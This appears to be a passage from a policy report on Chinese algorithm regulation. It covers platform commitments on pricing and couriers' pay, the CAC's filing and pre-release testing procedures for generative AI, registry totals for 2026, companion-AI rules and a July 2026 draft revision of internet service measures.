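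The CAC announced the first results on 8 May. It said 14 platforms had carried out 63 improvements and made 139 commitments (TechNode, *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules*, 2026). Meituan announced 13 measures, and the travel site Qunar set up a task force on price transparency.

Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reports that several platforms promised not to assign orders according to a worker's gender, age or past record of taking orders. The CAC said that platforms had made delivery times more flexible and largely ended fines for lateness. Platforms also promised not to charge people different prices because of their browsing history or spending power when the product and the "transaction conditions" are identical. A platform could still argue that a coupon or a different time of day changes the conditions.

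### Claims and evidence

In September 2026, Zhao Shitang, a deputy head of the Party's Central Social Work Department, said that a program to correct platform algorithms had grown from 8 major platforms in 2025 to 25, along with some local ones. According to Science and Technology Daily, Zhao told reporters that problems with unreasonable dispatching and opaque pay rules had eased. Some cities had begun to pause the delivery timer while couriers wait at red lights.

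By 10 November, 18 platforms in freight, ride-hailing, food delivery and parcel delivery had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers on labor rules and algorithms, as 中国青年网's *18家重点平台完成算法协商，覆盖新就业形态劳动者超2500万* (2026) reported. Meituan and Alibaba's Taobao delivery service had abolished fines for lateness. Didi and its rival T3 had written the local minimum hourly wage into their contracts, and the freight platform Huolala had promised to cut its overall commission to about 9 percent.

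These counts of 14, 25 and 18 platforms come from different programs, so they do not form a trend. They also measure participation and promises more than effects. A courier can easily check whether Meituan still deducts money for a late meal, and such specific changes deserve more credit than a general claim that dispatching has become fairer. But nearly all this information comes from officials and companies, and TechNode and MLex relay their announcements without testing them. An independent test might compare the prices that matched customers see, or couriers' deadlines and earnings before and after a change. The official announcements include no such test and mention no fines under the Provisions and no cancelled filings.

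The most credible evidence of the remaining problems comes from official sources that had little reason to exaggerate them. In May the CAC admitted that some platforms corrected only selected problems or would not act until their competitors did. It promised special inspections where necessary and penalties for serious violations. On 1 December Yang Dong wrote in the Party journal Qiushi (*促进网络平台健康规范发展*, 2026) that opaque algorithms, information cocoons, addictive designs and price discrimination still occurred on some platforms. Yang partly blamed scattered rules, because one change to an algorithm can affect content, competition, personal data and workers' rights at once, while separate laws and agencies deal with each.

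## Reuse of the registry for deep synthesis and generative AI, 2023 to 2026

When the CAC began to regulate AI-generated content, it reused the registry it already ran for recommendation algorithms. It issued two more sets of rules with other agencies, one on deep synthesis and one on generative AI, and both direct companies to file in that registry. Officials then added a second, stricter procedure, not described in either set of rules, for generative AI services.

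### Two new definitions

The heads of the CAC and of the ministries of industry and public security signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They took effect on 10 January 2023. According to the official text, the rules apply to anyone who uses deep synthesis technology to provide internet information services in China. Article 2 of the Provisions uses the same wording for algorithmic recommendation.

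The consultancy Asia Growth Partners, in *deep synthesis internet information services*, summarizes deep synthesis as deep learning, virtual reality and other "generative synthesis algorithms" that produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The Chinese term for these algorithms, 生成合成类算法, matches the first of the five types in the Provisions. The new rules therefore added specific duties, such as labeling, for an existing type. They also covered chatbots from the start. Article 17 requires prominent labels on "smart dialogue, smart writing" and similar services if they could confuse the public, according to the English text in CYRILLA, an online database of digital rights law.

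The deep synthesis rules changed the registry mainly by extending the filing requirement beyond companies that run services to "technical supporters" (技术支持者), which supply the technology to others. According to Han Kun's lawyers, both must file if they meet the filing criterion, and service providers must also carry out a security assessment before launching new products or functions that meet it.

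Baidu filed its model ERNIE (文心一言) once as a service provider, for the consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter, for products it sells to businesses. This example comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Because one model can have two entries in the registry, the number of entries is a poor guide to how many models exist.

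Seven agencies led by the CAC issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法) on 10 July 2023, three months after the first draft, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Because the scope depends on the audience, it covers foreign providers more clearly than the Provisions do. A foreign company that markets a chatbot to people in China is offering content to the Chinese public wherever its servers are.

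The three legal terms overlap but are not identical. A public chatbot falls under all of them. A face-swapping filter is plainly deep synthesis, but lawyers could dispute whether it generates content or only alters it. The Interim Measures do not cover a chatbot that a bank provides only to its own staff. Bit Wise reports that most generative AI models go through algorithm filing under the deep synthesis rules.

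Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers of generative AI services that meet the filing criterion to carry out a security assessment and to make, update and cancel registry filings under the Provisions. It sets no new form or deadline. Read literally, it lets a company launch a chatbot and file within ten working days, as it would for a new video feed, but Bit Wise found that practice was very different.

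### A second procedure

Bit Wise read Chinese policy documents and legal commentary, and between April and June 2024 it interviewed several lawyers who had guided AI companies through filing. The article does not name the lawyers or say how many there were. Some of the sources contradicted each other, and Bit Wise warned that the procedures were changing constantly. The account is therefore best read as a history of the system's first year.

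The lawyers spoke of a "dual registration system" (双备案制). A company usually began with ordinary algorithm filing, which was fairly easy and largely a formality. Many products needed nothing more. For generative AI products open to the public, such as chatbots and image generators, a much harder procedure followed, which the lawyers called large model filing. The company had to submit several attachments, including:

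- a security self-assessment report
- the service agreement for the model
- the rules for annotating training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company also created test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office could try the model before the public did. If the answers did not satisfy the officials, the company trained the model further and the officials tested it again, sometimes over several rounds. The CAC has not published what it tests for, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the content of the answers mattered most. That fits Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism.

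Some of the lawyers said the CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies, which Bit Wise could not identify. The sources disagreed about whether companies could start the procedure themselves or had to wait for the CAC to ask. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or just forwarded documents to Beijing. Bit Wise suggested this might differ by province.

Test accounts, unlike the registry's forms, let anyone at the CAC put a political question to a chatbot and judge the reply without knowing how the model works. But a test covers only the questions someone thought to ask, and it provides little evidence of how the model will behave with millions of users.

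The technical requirements have since become a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers training data, the model and the provider's safeguards. It is formally a recommended standard, but a company would be unwise to ignore it when preparing its self-assessment.

The CAC has also become more open about the procedure. In 2024 it did not use the lawyers' name for it, and when Bit Wise wrote, the central CAC had published only two lists of services that had completed it. It now issues regular notices. The latest, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November, calls the procedure generative AI service filing. It also describes a lighter procedure, generative AI registration (登记), which local offices handle for apps and functions that directly call an already filed model.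 Once an app is online, the company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently in the app or on the product's page.

One of the lawyers had told Bit Wise that the CAC could not keep up with the number of filings and was thinking of reserving the thorough review for a few high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. The lighter procedure serves the same purpose, but eligibility depends on whether the underlying model has already gone through filing rather than on risk. The notice does not distinguish between a recipe app and a legal adviser that call the same model.

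For example, if a travel company's assistant sends users' questions to a filed model and displays the answers, the company registers the assistant with the local office. If the company trains its own model and opens it to the public, it needs a generative AI service filing. If it retrains a filed model on its own booking data, it may no longer be calling that model "directly", so it would be wise to ask the local office before launch.

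The written rules do not yet match practice. Han Kun's April 2026 survey lists "filing or registration" of generative AI services as a duty under the Interim Measures, but Article 17 of the Measures mentions only algorithm filing and the security assessment. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

### Registration or license

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy have disagreed about whether this process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who said that many AI firms were "merely required to register their security assessment filings" with local CAC offices and did not need a license before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe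 and secure. Both use "register" or "registration" in the everyday sense, not for the lighter procedure called registration.

Zhang's description fits ordinary algorithm filing well, because companies file after launch and seldom find it difficult. It also seems to fit the lighter registration procedure. But it fits generative AI service filing poorly, because officials test those models before public release and can block a release by refusing the filing.

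For public generative AI services, Sheehan's reading is better than Zhang's. Zhang's view has some support, since no rule creates a license and companies never formally fail. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. But some companies could be stuck repeating this for a long time, which for them differs little from a refusal. The evidence of repeated testing dates from 2024, however, and the CAC's November 2026 notice does not describe how officials review a filing.

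The CAC publishes only completed filings, so nobody outside the government can calculate how often companies' filings succeed. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45 percent had completed the procedure. That figure is not a pass rate, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have wanted to offer them to the public, and other developers may still have been preparing to file.

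App stores add to the pressure on companies. Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules requires stores to check whether deep synthesis apps have completed their security assessments and filings, and to refuse or remove those that break the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. According to Han Kun, the store told developers that deep synthesis apps needed the proper licenses, including one from the industry ministry. The episode shows that an app without the right paperwork could be removed from the store before any regulator fined its developer. It does not show that algorithm filing had become a license, because the ministry's license is not an algorithm filing.

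Many products still reach users without meeting the rules. In July 2026 the CAC reported that it had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against abuses of AI, according to the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). These products may have broken various rules, so the figure does not measure how many companies skipped filing. But it is far higher than the number of generative AI services that had completed either procedure.

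### What the totals count

The CAC's notices give these cumulative totals for 2026:

| Date | Generative AI service filings | Generative AI registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 955 |

The number of filings was 190 in August 2024 and grew more than sixfold in a little over two years. Registrations are now growing faster. They rose by 60 percent between the end of June and the end of October 2026, compared with 26 percent for filings. A growing share of products therefore goes through only the lighter local procedure, as one would expect when more companies build on existing models.

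The CAC publishes deep synthesis filings separately, so these are not totals for the algorithm registry. A public chatbot may appear in both lists. If its developer also sells the model to businesses, as Baidu does, adding the lists together could count the same model three times. The totals are also cumulative, so they do not show how many services are still running.

### Phones, companions and virtual humans

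In 2026 the CAC began to announce filings for generative AI that runs on a phone instead of on a company's servers. Its notice of 15 July, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), lists seven such services, including "Apple智能" (Apple Intelligence). Apple's filing is a prominent example of a foreign company going through the procedure. Three more on-device services completed it in September and October. The legal definition covers these services because it depends on whether a company offers generated content to the public and does not mention where the computation happens.

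On the same day, new rules on "human-like interaction" took effect. Five agencies had issued them on 10 April, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules cover AI, such as a virtual partner, that imitates a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude services like customer support, work assistants and study tools that do not provide this kind of interaction. The December 2025 draft had referred only to "emotional interaction", so adding "ongoing" narrowed the definition.

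These rules are more precise than the Provisions about when a company must carry out a security assessment. Han Kun's survey lists these triggers:

- launching a human-like service or adding such functions to an existing one
- a major change caused by new technology
- reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- possible risks to national security or the public interest
- other situations that regulators specify

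The company sends its report to the provincial cyberspace office. Since every launch requires an assessment, the user numbers matter mainly for services that grow after launch. The survey does not list filing among the main duties for these services, but the CAC's November notice includes one human-like service among the generative AI filings completed in September and October. At least one provider has therefore gone through the general procedure for generative AI.

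Draft rules on digital virtual humans, such as virtual presenters and AI actors, would also require security assessments and algorithm filing, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* (2026). The consultation ran from April to 6 May.

Filing has also gained a use outside the CAC's rules. Measures on AI ethics that took effect in March 2026 require outside experts to re-examine three kinds of high-risk work, including algorithms that can guide "social consciousness", a phrase close to the filing criterion. Han Kun notes that a project may skip this step if it has completed a filing under the recommendation, deep synthesis or generative AI rules and that filing included an ethics review.

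### The draft revision of July 2026

On 3 July 2026 the CAC opened a second consultation on a full revision of the State Council's measures on internet information services, which date from 2000. *China seeks to rewrite internet rulebook, expand AI and platform oversight* (MLex, 2026) reports that the revision would expand the measures from 27 articles to 94. The measures are an administrative regulation and rank above the Provisions, so the revision would fit the pattern Creemers described in 2021, in which duties move from ministry rules into higher legislation.

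A new part of the draft covers "intelligent information services", meaning internet information services that use AI. Many of the requirements that CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports from this part repeat existing rules, including the duty to label AI-generated content and the Provisions' limits on user tags and trending lists. The financial news outlet Yicai (2026) adds that the draft would bar companies from forcing people to use intelligent services and would strengthen protection for workers whose jobs are directly tied to platforms.

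The draft also requires services that meet the filing criterion to carry out security assessments under the relevant national rules, which would put that duty into an administrative regulation. The summaries by CCTV News and Yicai do not mention algorithm filing, but the draft may still require it. Even if it does not, the filing duty in the Provisions would continue unless the agencies repealed or amended them.

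The draft also shows how Chinese drafters word a permission requirement. Article 8, in the text published by Xinhua, forbids anyone to provide an internet information service without approval (核准) from the telecom regulator. Article 16 uses the word for filing (备案) for the duty to report to the police within 30 days after a service connects to the network. In its wording, algorithm filing under the Provisions resembles the police filing. Generative AI service filing is also called filing but, at least as the lawyers described it in 2024, works much more like the approval.

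Comments on the draft closed on 2 August. It was still a draft on 27 August, when *China Legal Update*, a bulletin from the Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, listed it among proposed laws and regulations (射手矢, 森脇 and colleagues, 2026).
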